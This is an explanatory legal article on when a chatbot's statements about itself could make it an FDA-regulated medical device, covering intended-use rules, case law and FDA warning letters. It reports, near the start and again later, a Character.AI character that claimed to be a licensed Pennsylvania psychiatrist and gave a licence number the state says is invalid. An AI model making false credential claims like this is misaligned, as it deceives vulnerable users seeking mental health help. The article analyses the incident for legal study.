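# When an AI model's claims about itself trigger medical device regulation

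## How software becomes a medical device, and what a model can say about itself

In the United States, software is a medical device when the people responsible for it intend it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such software, infers their intent from labeling, advertising, design and the circumstances of sale. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make intent harder to infer because they generate statements about themselves that nobody at the company wrote or approved.

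The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed in court that May, describes a state investigator's conversation on Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters. He told a character named Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it held a Pennsylvania licence, it said yes and gave a licence number, which the state says is invalid.

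Pennsylvania sued under its medical licensing law, not device law, but the same statements raise a question for the FDA. If a company never describes its chatbot as a medical product, and the chatbot tells a user that it is a psychiatrist who can assess him for medication, has the company put a medical device on the market?

### The definition and the word "intended"

Section 201(h)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which stands in the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, begins with a list of objects: instruments, machines, contrivances, implants and "similar or related" articles, together with their components and accessories. An article from the list is a device if it meets any one of these tests:

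- the National Formulary or the United States Pharmacopeia, the official compendia, recognises it;
- it is intended for use in diagnosing disease or other conditions, or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease;
- it is intended to affect the structure or any function of the body.

A device also must not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in or on the body or by being metabolized, which rules out most drugs. The definition mentions software only once, in a closing sentence that excludes some of it.

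No compendium lists chatbots, so whether conversational software is a device depends on its intended use. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of an app that switches on an LED. If the manufacturer intends it to light up objects in general, the app is not a device. If the manufacturer promotes it as a lamp for doctors examining patients, its intended use is close to that of an ophthalmoscope, though the code may be identical. An FDA regulation defines intended use as the objective intent of those legally responsible for the labeling, meaning intent that an outsider can infer from evidence.

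The FDA applies the definition to software functions, not to technologies or platforms. It treats an app that checks heart tracings for irregularities the same way on a phone as on a desktop computer, and running the app does not make the phone a device. Software that performs a medical purpose without being part of a physical device is called "software as a medical device". The functions the FDA says it will oversee include analysing a particular patient's information to give that patient, or another lay user, a diagnosis or treatment recommendation. The same language model could therefore be part of a device in one company's product and not in another's, and a single chat window could contain a device function alongside many functions unrelated to medicine.

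Congress removed five kinds of software function from the definition of a medical device in 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies* (2019) reprints the first four provisions below, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) summarises all five.

- Administrative software for a health care facility, such as billing and scheduling, is not a device.
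- Software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease or condition.
- Electronic patient records are outside the definition if they do the work of a paper chart, come from or pass through health professionals, belong to certified health IT and are not meant to interpret the data.
- Software that transfers, stores, converts or displays test results and similar data is outside it, unless the function is intended to interpret or analyse them.
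- Some clinical decision support, which gives recommendations about care, is outside it when the user is a health professional who can independently review the basis for the recommendation.

Each of these exclusions also depends on what the function is intended for. The lifestyle exclusion is the most likely to matter to makers of companion chatbots. It covers claims about relaxation, self-esteem or sleep management, but not a claim about treating an anxiety disorder.

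### What follows from being a device

Device status brings duties that grow with risk. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for an advisory committee, describes how these duties apply to mental health software. Devices fall into three classes, and companies in all three must meet general controls, which include registering with the FDA, listing the device, running a quality system, and reporting adverse events, corrections and removals. Class I devices carry the lowest risk, and most need no review before sale. Class II devices carry moderate risk, and the FDA can add special controls suited to the type of device, such as clinical testing or specific warnings. Class III devices carry the highest risk and need premarket approval, in which the company must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on a comparison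 to an older product.

Most Class II devices reach the market through premarket notification, known as 510(k) after its section of the Act. The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. If a device of low to moderate risk has no predicate, the company can file a De Novo request asking the FDA to classify the new type of device.

Generative products fit the 510(k) route badly. The comparison with the predicate covers intended use as well as technology, and an open-ended chatbot's uses have no obvious limit. Even when the intended use is the same, a generative device is likely to differ from a non-generative predicate in ways that raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, according to FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). It is therefore more likely to need De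 Novo classification or premarket approval, which require more evidence.

The authorisation record is consistent with this. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly through 510(k), and the Congressional Research Service found no sign that any of them was generative. In March 2026, however, the agency gave "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up development and review, to a patient-facing generative application from RecovryAI. As of November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI, so a company that discovered its chatbot was a device for treating depression would have had no authorised AI product to compare it with.

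A company that sells a device without the required review can face a charge that the product is adulterated or misbranded. Under the statute, a device is adulterated if it lacks the premarket approval it needs, even if it isn't contaminated. It is misbranded if its maker skipped a required 510(k) notification, or if its labeling is "false or misleading in any particular", as the U.S. Code's *Misbranded drugs and devices* puts it. Neither charge requires proof of harm. Whether a chatbot is a device therefore matters a great deal to the company selling it, because if it is, the company may have been in breach since launch.

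### Devices that the FDA leaves alone

The FDA has announced that it does not intend to enforce these duties for much of the software that meets the definition. It calls this policy enforcement discretion and reserves it for low-risk software. One mental health example is software that helps patients with a diagnosed psychiatric condition maintain their coping skills by offering a "skill of the day" that they can open when their anxiety rises. The policy also covers software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to provide a list of possible conditions and advice on when to see a clinician. Many people ask chatbots for similar help.

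Enforcement discretion is weaker protection than a statutory exclusion. The software is still a device, the agency's promise not to enforce the requirements applies only "at this time", and the guidance binds neither the agency nor anyone else.

It is also unclear how far discretion extends when a model writes the output. The FDA's 2024 paper discusses an app that looks up known interactions between a herb and a drug, which currently falls under discretion. If a company rebuilds the app on a generative model and keeps the same stated purpose, the app may start steering patients to a different herb and drug combination, which is a treatment recommendation. FDA staff described such output as "beyond its intended use", yet they also wrote that such a product could fall under device oversight. They did not explain how the two statements fit together. The paper was for discussion only and sets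 no policy. Output can depart from an intended use, but it is unsettled whether output can also help to establish one, and much of what follows addresses that question.

### Labeling and advertising

A label is the written, printed or graphic matter on an article's immediate container. Section 201(m) defines labeling more broadly, as all labels and any other written, printed or graphic matter that is on the article or its packaging, or that accompanies the article. Most of the disputes are over the word "accompanying". FDA interprets it liberally in *Device Labeling*, counting posters, brochures and instruction books, including material that is brought together with the device only after shipment.

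Advertising, roughly, is promotion that reaches people apart from the product, such as a television spot. The Federal Trade Commission Act distinguishes it from labeling, defining a false advertisement in *15 USC 55* as one "other than labeling" that is misleading in a material respect. In practice the two overlap heavily, and the FDA quotes an appellate court's view that "most, if not all advertising, is labeling". The distinction matters more for misbranding, where the basic charge concerns labeling, than for intended use, where the FDA accepts both as evidence.

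Software does not come in a box, so its nearest equivalents to labeling are the app store description, the opening screen and the help pages, all of which people write. A chatbot's replies are also written matter inside the product, but Congress drafted the definition of labeling for leaflets and packaging and did not provide for a product that writes its own text.

### Where a chatbot's sentences come from

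A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer trains it on a huge collection of books, articles, code and social media posts until it can estimate which word is likely to come next in a passage. To reply, it picks a likely next word (strictly, a fragment of a word), adds it to the conversation, and repeats until the reply is complete.

The model does not check a register of doctors in that loop unless someone has connected it to one. After a line in which a doctor confirms that she is licensed, the model is likely to produce a plausible licence number, whether or not any doctor holds it. Such a fluent falsehood is usually called a hallucination. A slight change in how a user phrases a request can also produce a different answer, as the FDA notes.

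Several parties influence how a model is likely to continue a text. The developer chooses the training data and can train the model to decline certain roles, such as that of a clinician. Most developers of large models build them for many tasks, and the FDA accepts that such models are generally not intended for use as medical devices.

The deployer is the company that offers users a product built on the model. It chooses the name, interface and marketing, and it usually writes a system prompt, which contains instructions the model receives before the user's first message. The deployer can use this prompt to tell the model to play a nurse or to forbid it to suggest diagnoses. These choices are deliberate and leave a written record. The FDA lists built-in prompting among the design details that may matter in its review of a generative device. It adds that the steps a company takes to fine-tune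 a model (train it further for a specific use) may determine the device's intended use.

Users influence a model's answers through their messages, and a leading question can draw out an answer that the model would not otherwise have produced. On Character.AI, users also write the characters, over eighteen million by Pennsylvania's count. According to the law firm Dechert, one of these was Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." A member of the public therefore supplied the sort of instruction that a deployer would normally put in a system prompt. Character Technologies, which runs the site on its own model, was both developer and deployer. The company, the user who wrote the character and the investigator who asked about a licence all influenced the reply, but the model generated it. Hoodline's *PA Calls Out Fake Shrink Bot as State Sues Character AI* (2026)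 reports the company's response that its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment.

Device law puts its duties on manufacturers. The FDA's 2022 policy defines a manufacturer as anyone who designs, labels or sets the specifications for device software, including a company that gives users access to a device function through a website subscription. The definition excludes app stores and providers of general hosting or development tools. The FDA issued the policy two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its examples don't include a company that rents out a language model or a user who writes a character for other people to talk to.

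### Three kinds of statement

What a model produces about medicine can bear on its legal status in different ways, and it helps to have separate names for them.

- A credential claim is a statement that the model is a clinician or holds a licence: "I am a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania."
- A purpose claim is a statement that the model can do something medical, or is meant to: "I can diagnose skin conditions from a photo."
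- Medical output performs a medical task, whether or not the model describes itself: "That rash is probably shingles."

Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a chatbot can name a condition such as shingles right after saying it is not a doctor, and a character can claim to have a medical degree and then talk only about football.

Credential claims fall most naturally under licensing law, which in Pennsylvania bars anyone but a medical doctor from holding themselves out as authorised to practise medicine. They fit device law less well, because a licence belongs to a person and only indirectly indicates what a piece of software is for. A purpose claim is much more like a statement in a manufacturer's brochure, although the manufacturer didn't write it. Medical output makes no claim about the model, but it is evidence of what the software does, and diagnosis of an individual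 lay user is among the functions that the FDA has said it will oversee. Real conversations mix these kinds. When the investigator asked whether Emilie could assess him for medication, the chatbot replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor", which is both a credential claim and a purpose claim.

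## Intended use: whose intent, and what evidence shows it

Whether a chatbot's claim about its purpose can help make it a medical device depends largely on one paragraph of federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4. The FDA issued the first version in 1952 and last revised it in 2021. The government's online edition, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), still showed the 2021 text in July 2026.

As written, the paragraph only defines "intended uses" for a few other regulations. One of them, eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use*, covers directions that let a lay person use a device safely for its intended purposes, so a company may also have to give customers new directions when its product acquires a new intended use. In practice, the FDA and the courts also use the paragraph to decide whether a product is a device.

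### The regulation phrase by phrase

The regulation begins with "objective intent". In *United States v. Facteau*, a decision of the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, Lipez (2023) compared it to contract law, which also judges agreement by what people say and do. Objective evidence can be private, so an internal email about how to sell a product qualifies even if no customer ever sees it. In two cases that the FDA discusses in the preamble to its final rule (Federal Register, 2021), trial judges told jurors to ask what a reasonable person would conclude the maker or seller intended.

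The relevant intent is that of the "persons legally responsible for the labeling", usually the manufacturer. The intended use can change after the product leaves the manufacturer, and a distributor or seller who intends a different use must supply labeling for it. A company that licenses a general-purpose model and sells it as a symptom checker seems to be such a seller, so its intent would matter as well as the developer's. Customers are not among the persons responsible for labeling, and in *United States v. Travia* (2001), a federal district court in Washington, D.C., said that their intent could be relevant only if it helped to show the seller's.

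The next words are "or their representatives", and sales staff are the obvious example. In *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2020), the proposal that led to the current text, FDA counted any claim made "by or on behalf of a firm" and defined firms to include representatives that are individuals or corporate entities. A language model is neither, so it is unclear whether its output could ever count as a representative's statement.

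The regulation then names three kinds of evidence. The first is these persons' "expressions", such as labeling claims, advertising, and oral or written statements. An expression can be implicit, and the FDA's examples include the product names "e-Cialis" and "CardioCalm". But if a chief executive shows colleagues a slide projecting sales of an approved product for an unapproved use that is already standard care, the slide alone does not establish a new intended use.

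The FDA added "design or composition" to the text in 2021, although it maintains that it had always considered both. The agency's examples include a stent (a tube that holds a passage in the body open) sized for a use other than the stated one, and a device whose software can diagnose although its stated use does not include diagnosis. The phrase also affects companies outside medicine. *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021), a note on consumer products from the law firm Sidley, highlights the FDA's statement that a product's characteristics can help to show that its maker intends it to affect the body.

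Some commenters objected that this would discourage companies from making products with several uses. The FDA disagreed and gave a software example. When it reviews a device, it may leave aside a function that the company has built in but locked, and the company must obtain any authorisation it needs before unlocking that function. The example concerns software already under review, but it suggests that a function users can reach matters more than one they cannot. A stent's diameter can point to one particular use. It is harder to say how much a general-purpose model's design proves, because its ability to name a disease comes from the same training that lets it summarise a contract.

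"Circumstances surrounding the distribution" covers who buys the product, where, and how. The FDA's examples include balloons of laughing gas on sale outside a rock concert, and a company that repeatedly visits a doctor and leaves large numbers of free samples when none of the doctor's patients belong to the group the product is approved for. The circumstances may also show intent if the company knows the product is "offered or used" for a purpose that its labels and advertising don't mention.

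The older text, which governed *Facteau*, had "offered and used". The change from "and" to "or" could matter a great deal to a software company that never offers its product for medical purposes but knows that customers use it for them. One commenter asked the FDA to delete "or used", because a company doesn't control what doctors do with its product. The agency refused, reasoning that the company's knowledge of the use may be relevant.

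### From the knowledge sentence to the 2021 rule

Before 2021, the paragraph contained a sentence that worried manufacturers for years. It required a manufacturer that knew, or had notice, that people were going to use its device for purposes other than those it offered the device for to provide labeling for those purposes too. Shapiro (2021) quotes the sentence in full in *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, a post on a food and drug law blog.

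Doctors may lawfully use a cleared device for a purpose the FDA has not cleared, which is called off-label use, and manufacturers often know that they do. Companies feared that knowing about an off-label use would oblige them to add directions for it, which would require a new authorisation. They feared that every sale would be illegal until the FDA granted it, even though the doctors were acting lawfully.

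In September 2015 the FDA proposed to delete the sentence. The final rule of January 2017 kept a revised version, which required a manufacturer to supply the extra labeling if "the totality of the evidence" established that it objectively intended the new use. Industry groups filed a petition the next month, arguing that the totality test was a new and unsupported legal standard and that the FDA had adopted it without fair notice.

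That version never took effect. According to a note in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2022), the FDA delayed the effective date from February to March 2017, then to March 2018, and then indefinitely. In September 2020 the agency proposed to withdraw the 2017 wording and replace it. It received about fifteen comments and published the final rule on August 2, 2021. The rule took effect on September 1.

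The phrase "totality of the evidence" does not appear in the current section 801.4. Readers can easily think it does, because the 2022 edition of the Code still printed the abandoned text below the text in force. The practical difference may be small, since the FDA still considers any relevant source of evidence. The agency says that one piece of evidence may be decisive in some cases, while in others several pieces together establish the intended use.

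Another edit in 2021 attracted less attention. King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Intended Use Regulations* shows the almost identical changes to the parallel regulation for drugs. Under the old wording, a company's expressions determined its intent, and circumstances "may" also show it. Now expressions, design and circumstances all "may" show it. The new wording gives less support than the old to the argument that a company's claims take priority over other evidence.

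### What a company may know

The final rule replaced the sentence about a firm's knowledge with a limit on using that knowledge as evidence of intent. The FDA will not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use of a device "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using the device that way. The limit applies only to devices that the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised, or that are exempt from premarket notification.

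One commenter wanted the word "solely" removed because it implies that knowledge can still count when combined with other evidence. The FDA confirmed that it can. In one of its examples, a drug company sees that medical practices treating only children are ordering a product approved only for adults. If the company does not direct its sales staff to those practices, its knowledge alone does not establish a new intended use. Shapiro also wanted "solely" removed, but thought it unlikely that the government could bring a case based on knowledge of lawful off-label use without significant unlawful promotion as well.

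The FDA states in footnotes to both the proposal and the final rule that this limit does not apply to products "not already legally marketed as medical products for at least one use". A general-purpose chatbot normally has no authorised medical use, so the limit does not cover it. Most chatbot users are also not health care providers, so even if a chatbot were authorised, the limit would not cover what patients do with it at home.

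A company's knowledge of how people use its chatbot doesn't necessarily make the chatbot a device. The regulation provides only that such knowledge "may" show intent, and it leaves open how much would be enough. But the FDA lists known use of an unapproved product as a type of evidence, and gives the example of herbal products that people use to manage pain. A company that publishes research on how many of its users ask about their symptoms is creating evidence of this kind.

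### Does intended use require a claim?

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether a product can have a medical intended use if nobody has claimed one for it in the marketplace. On the narrow reading, the government must point to something the company told its customers. The FDA holds the broader view that any relevant evidence can establish intended use.

Most of the support for the narrow reading comes from the dispute over cigarettes. In 1996 the FDA asserted authority over them, relying partly on evidence other than promotional claims. The Fourth Circuit ruled against the agency in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. FDA* (1998), observing that no court had ever found a product to be intended for use as a drug or device without manufacturer claims about its use. The Supreme Court affirmed in 2000 without deciding whether such claims were required. The four dissenting justices rejected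 the narrow reading, noting that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed".

Its supporters can also cite the FDA's own chief counsel, Daniel Troy, who wrote to Applied Digital Systems in 2002 that it was "well settled" that intended use is determined with reference to marketing claims. A New York district court had likewise stressed marketing representations in *American Health Products Co. v. Hayes* (1983).

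The FDA can cite a long list of decisions that support the broad reading. In *V.E. Irons, Inc. v. United States* (1957), the First Circuit held that courts may look to "all relevant sources", and other appeals courts have adopted similar language. This language is sometimes broader than the facts of the case required. In *V.E. Irons*, for example, the sources were sales literature and oral statements made in connection with sales, which would also have satisfied the narrow reading.

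Other decisions did rely on more than claims. In *United States v. Storage Spaces* (1985), the Ninth Circuit concluded that products labeled "incense" and "not for drug use" were drugs, because the overall circumstances showed that the seller meant them as cocaine substitutes. In *Travia*, the court reasoned that people selling balloons of nitrous oxide in the parking lot of a rock concert did not need labels, since buyers could learn what they needed to know from the setting. A missing label could even strengthen the case against the sellers. In the *Toftness Radiation Detector* case (1984), which involved a chiropractic instrument, the Seventh Circuit relied partly on testimony that chiropractors had treated patients with it and on how the defendant arranged and charged for their training.

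*United States v. 789 Cases of Latex Surgeons' Gloves*, which a federal district court in Puerto Rico decided in 1992, involved something closer to an ordinary consumer product. The government sought to condemn gloves, and the cornstarch stored with them, from a rodent-infested facility. The manufacturer argued that it did not intend the gloves for medical procedures. The court held that they were devices because the manufacturer's only customer, the United States government, bought the gloves solely for medical use, and the cornstarch was of a type used only with medical gloves. In the court's view, a manufacturer's denial of intent was not enough, and who actually bought the product and how they used it counted along with labeling claims.

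The case helps the FDA, but it is a limited precedent for chatbots. A district court decided it, so other courts don't have to follow it. The evidence also all supported one intended use, because the only buyer had only one use for the gloves. A chatbot company has millions of customers, many of whom want help with non-medical tasks such as homework.

*Facteau* is the most thorough recent treatment of intended use. The FDA cleared Stratus, a small perforated balloon that surgeons place in a patient's sinuses, as a spacer to be filled with saline. Its maker, Acclarent, had designed it to release a steroid called Kenalog over about two weeks. The company had matched the pore size to the steroid's thickness, and saline ran straight out. Sales trainers taught new staff to ask surgeons leading questions that would bring up the steroid, and Stratus generated $33.5 million in revenue between 2008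 and 2011. A jury convicted the former chief executive, William Facteau, and the former head of sales, Patrick Fabian, of misdemeanor charges of distributing an adulterated and misbranded device.

Fabian argued on appeal that the jury should have considered only promotional statements to people outside the company. The First Circuit disagreed, reading *Brown & Williamson* and *Hayes* as showing that claims are important evidence, not that they are the only evidence. It gave little weight to Troy's letter, which was an informal reply to one company and did not bind the FDA. The defendants also argued that the broad reading was too vague for anyone to know what was forbidden. Lipez replied that a law is not unconstitutionally vague merely because it may be hard to tell in a close case whether there is enough evidence of intent, and that this case was not close.

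*Facteau* applied the text from before 2021, which did not mention design. The parties agreed that the product was a device and disputed which use Acclarent intended for it, and the company had promoted the steroid use extensively. The decision is strong authority on what evidence a jury may consider, but it offers less guidance on a product whose maker has never mentioned medicine.

The FDA's main policy argument is that a claims requirement would be easy to evade. A company could label a drug as potpourri that is "not for human consumption" and sell it to customers who knew it was a drug. The agency cites *United States v. Johnson* (2006), in which a man sold the active ingredient of a cough medicine for recreational use and five of his customers died within four months. Commenters replied that the FDA could use its powers over food and supplements in such cases. The agency answered that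 these powers don't cover every such product, and that a product isn't illegal just because it falls outside the definition of food.

The case law strongly favors the broad reading. The FDA says "very few, if any" decisions have excluded evidence of intended use because it was not promotional. But the agency concedes that claims may be especially significant when a product has no therapeutic or physiological effect. Its example is a 1963 case in which a court found that honey was a drug because the seller had promoted it as a panacea.

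If proving intended use requires a market claim, the government would have to show that a model's unscripted statement is the company's claim. If any relevant evidence can prove intended use, the government could also argue that the statement shows how the company designed the product or what it knew about the product's use, without attributing the words to the company.

### Truthful speech as evidence of intent

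The First Amendment protects much commercial speech, so manufacturers object when the government uses truthful statements about a product to prove illegal intent. They argue that a company should be able to describe an off-label use accurately, since a doctor may lawfully use the device that way. If that description becomes evidence in a prosecution, they say, the government is in effect punishing the speech.

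In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the Second Circuit held that the conviction of a drug company's sales representative violated the First Amendment. Prosecutors had argued repeatedly that his promotion of an off-label use was itself the crime. A New York district court went further in *Amarin Pharma v. FDA* (2015) and declared that truthful promotion of this kind could not be the basis for a misbranding prosecution. The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Facteau* (2023) describes a similar challenge to the Acclarent convictions. The foundation, which filed a brief supporting reversal, argued that the rules discriminate by content, viewpoint and speaker, and pointed out that the jury had found no false or misleading statements.

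The FDA makes three replies in the preamble. First, it argues that the regulation describes evidence and does not restrict speech, and that the 2021 changes concern design and knowledge, which are usually not speech. Second, it relies on *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), where the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not stop prosecutors from using a person's words to prove motive or intent. The D.C. Circuit applied that principle to FDA law in *Whitaker v. Thompson* (2004). Third, the FDA argues that its approach would survive even if the First Amendment applied. Under the usual test for commercial speech, speech that is misleading or concerns unlawful activity has no protection, and the government may restrict other commercial speech if the restriction directly advances a substantial public interest and is suitably tailored to it. The FDA considers the review of medical products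 before sale to be such an interest.

The First Circuit accepted the second reply in *Facteau*. It distinguished *Caronia* because the case against Acclarent's executives rested on much more than their words, including the product's design and internal discussions of regulatory strategy. McConnell (2023), on a blog about drug and device litigation, draws the same contrast between a sales representative whose only job was promotion and executives who may have deliberately created a device for an off-label use. According to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *U.S. v. Facteau*, the verdict was the first time the government had overcome a First Amendment defense in an off-label promotion case, after more than fifteen years of losses.

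The trial judge had also told jurors that they could treat truthful promotion as evidence but could not convict "based solely on" it. That protection concerned a cleared device. In *United States v. Caputo* (2008), the Seventh Circuit held that for a product with no authorisation, there was "no lawful activity for speech to promote".

In *Whitaker*, the D.C. Circuit held that the government may use speech to infer an intent that makes an otherwise lawful sale illegal. The court directly addressed the apparent circularity of applying this to an everyday product, whose sale is unlawful only because of what the seller said about it. In a later case about e-cigarettes, the same court gave the example of a copper bracelet that a seller markets as a cure for arthritis. The free speech objection concerns truthful speech, so it would be of little use to a company defending a chatbot that had invented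 a medical licence number.

### The rule applied to a laser pointer

The FDA mentions products labeled as laser pointers that their makers or distributors intended for treating serious conditions such as cancer and diabetes. The table uses a simpler example, a business that sells ordinary laser pointers for lectures. Each row takes that business and adds one fact that might suggest it intends the pointers for treating arthritis.

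| Added fact | Phrase in section 801.4 | If a market claim is required | If any relevant evidence counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product page promises relief from arthritis | Expressions | A device | A device |
| An internal plan names arthritis patients as the target market | Expressions | Not a device | Evidence of medical intent, perhaps not enough alone |
| The seller adds a strap that holds the beam against a knee | Design or composition | Not a device | Strong evidence, since lecturers have no use for the strap |
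| The seller supplies only arthritis clinics | Circumstances surrounding the distribution | Not a device | Strong evidence, as with the surgeons' gloves |
| Some buyers shine the pointer on sore joints, and the seller finds out | Circumstances, including knowledge | Not a device | Relevant, but probably weak if most buyers give lectures |

The last row is closest to the case of a company that owns a general-purpose chatbot and never mentions medicine, but knows that people ask the chatbot about their symptoms. The 2021 limit on knowledge would protect neither this company nor the seller of laser pointers, because neither product has any authorised medical use. The seller still has a good answer: almost everyone buys laser pointers to point at things. The company can give a similar answer about its chatbot's many other uses, until the chatbot tells a user that it treats arthritis. If that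 claim counted as the company's own expression, it would belong in the first row. Otherwise, it might still be evidence of the chatbot's design or of what the company knew.

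## Marketing claims that turned products into devices

The FDA can send a company a warning letter based on its own view of a product's intended use, without first going to court. In the letters discussed here, the agency lists the alleged violations, quotes some of the evidence, requests a reply within fifteen business days and mentions seizure, injunctions and civil penalties as possible next steps. The letters are accusations rather than court rulings, but they show in detail how the agency interprets what a company writes about its software.

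### Software that analyses how people move

*AI Claims — Yay or Oy?*, a bulletin from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, discusses one such letter from August 2025 without naming the company. The details match FDA's *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025), a letter to a company in Bellevue, Washington, about SeniorLife.AI, an app that uses computer vision to analyse how older people walk and balance.

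SeniorLife had registered the app as measuring exercise equipment, a type of device for uses such as redeveloping muscles or restoring motion to joints. Companies can sell this type without a 510(k) if they keep to those uses. The FDA concluded from SeniorLife's website that the app had a different use, which was to screen for and "pre-diagnose" problems with mobility and cognition. It quoted these claims, among others:

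- a "Mobility Health Agent" identifies fall risk, "recommends interventions" and tracks a patient's mobility over time;
- a "Cognitive Health Agent" uses a five-minute gaze test on an iPad to detect "early signs of Alzheimer's";
- AI models on a server "assess risks and recommend therapies";
- a gait and balance test measures irregularities that "can be early predictors of Alzheimer's";
- the software helps a caregiver to perform tests that give "a quick pre-diagnosis".

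SeniorLife had already registered the app as a device, so these claims did not make it one. They took it out of the exempt type, so the company needed FDA review before selling it. Arnall Golden Gregory's bulletin says the claims went beyond a 510(k)-cleared purpose, but the letter mentions only the registration, not a clearance.

The bulletin also attributes the outcome largely to the company's references to artificial intelligence, but the FDA gave a narrower reason. It distinguished measuring exercise from analysing a patient's data to screen for or diagnose a specific condition, and it called the second a new intended use. By that reasoning, a company can report how long someone takes to stand up and walk ten feet, but it makes a diagnostic claim if it presents the result as a sign of Alzheimer's. The law firm points out that words such as "detect" and "predict" can make a claim diagnostic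 even if it never mentions diagnosis, though SeniorLife explicitly used the term "pre-diagnosis".

The FDA had used almost the same reasoning six months earlier in *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025), a letter to a Denver company that had relied on the same exemption for its product Exer Scan. Exer was more direct on its website, where it invited customers to "Use Clinical AI to Diagnose and Treat MSK Disorders" (musculoskeletal disorders) and offered screening for patients with Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. In both cases inspectors also found that the company lacked basic quality procedures required of device makers, such as a system for handling complaints.

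SeniorLife faced a further charge because its app store pages carried the FDA logo and the words "FDA Approved", and its website said "FDA Certified", though the FDA had neither approved nor certified the app. This resembles a chatbot's credential claim, since both falsely suggest that an authority has vouched for the product. The FDA treated the website as labeling and charged the company with misbranding because that labeling was false. It did not use the false claim of approval as evidence of what the app was for.

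### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

In 2025 the fitness band company WHOOP was offering a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, which gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. On July 14 the FDA sent the company a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), alleging that the feature was an unauthorised device and therefore adulterated and misbranded.

WHOOP had been more careful with its wording than SeniorLife. Its website presented the estimates as "a new way to understand how blood pressure affects their performance and well-being", and WHOOP did not offer to diagnose anything in the passages that the FDA quoted. It took more risk when it listed the feature as an example of its "medical-grade health & performance insights" and told users that "Higher blood pressure may be an indicator of poor sleep."

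The company met with the FDA twice in May 2025 and followed up with a letter in June. It argued that the feature fell outside the device definition because the company did not intend it for diagnosing or treating disease. It also relied on the statutory exclusion for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease.

The FDA mainly answered that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension" (abnormally low and high blood pressure). A company that intends to provide the estimate therefore intends a medical use, whatever it calls the feature. The agency noted that it had cleared other blood pressure products as devices even though their labeling never mentioned diagnosing hypertension. WHOOP showed a daily range and midpoint, while other products gave a current reading, but the FDA did not think this changed the intended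 use.

The FDA said that WHOOP's sentence about higher blood pressure "bolstered" its conclusion, as did the feature's gauge, which used green, yellow and orange to mark a target range. WHOOP had published disclaimers, but the agency gave them little weight, partly because it had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

The lifestyle exclusion failed for the same reason, since a feature inherently associated with diagnosis could not be unrelated to disease. The FDA added that the feature did not "maintain" or "encourage" a healthy lifestyle, because it implied that blood pressure might be causing a user's poor sleep. This second point is less convincing, because wellness products often encourage better habits by telling people that one thing about their bodies affects another.

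The agency also considered the feature too risky for its general wellness policy. A falsely low estimate could reassure someone who has hypertension, which often causes no symptoms. A doctor who then got a high reading might attribute it to "white coat" hypertension, a rise that occurs in medical settings, and leave the patient untreated. The FDA listed stroke, heart attack and kidney failure among the possible results.

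The problem for SeniorLife and Exer was their marketing claims, and they might have stayed within their exemption if their websites had claimed less. But under the FDA's 2025 reasoning, WHOOP would still have been selling a device if it had deleted "medical-grade", because the agency relied mainly on the product's function. That reasoning would also count against a company whose chatbot names likely diseases, since naming a disease is at least as close to diagnosis as estimating blood pressure is.

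Some food and drug lawyers thought the FDA had gone too far. *Blood Pressure Rising*, a blog post by Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), calls the letter "an aggressive approach" in its title. The post notes that less than a month earlier the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy, had told a congressional committee that he would like all Americans to use wearables, and had named WHOOP's as an example. According to the law firm Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2025), the letter also came only days after the FDA had cleared the first wearable blood pressure monitor, so a competitor had just gone through the process that WHOOP was declining to enter.

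Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reports that WHOOP said in August it would not disable the feature. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices* quotes a September safety communication in which the FDA repeated its position that blood pressure devices were not intended solely for wellness, were not low risk, and needed authorisation.

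### The January 2026 guidance

On January 6, 2026, FDA replaced its 2019 wellness policy with *General Wellness* (2026) without first inviting public comment, as Boubker (2026) notes in *Digital Health Policy*. The basic test stayed the same. A general wellness product must be intended only for general wellness and must be low risk, which rules out anything invasive or implanted and anything that uses a potentially dangerous technology such as a laser.

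A company can make two kinds of wellness claim. The first concerns general health and mentions no disease, such as an app's promise of better sleep or less stress. The second mentions a chronic disease but promises only that a healthy lifestyle "may help to reduce the risk of" it or "may help living well with" it, and the link between lifestyle and disease must be generally accepted. According to a table in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), software with only the first kind of claim is outside the device definition, while software with the second kind depends on enforcement discretion.

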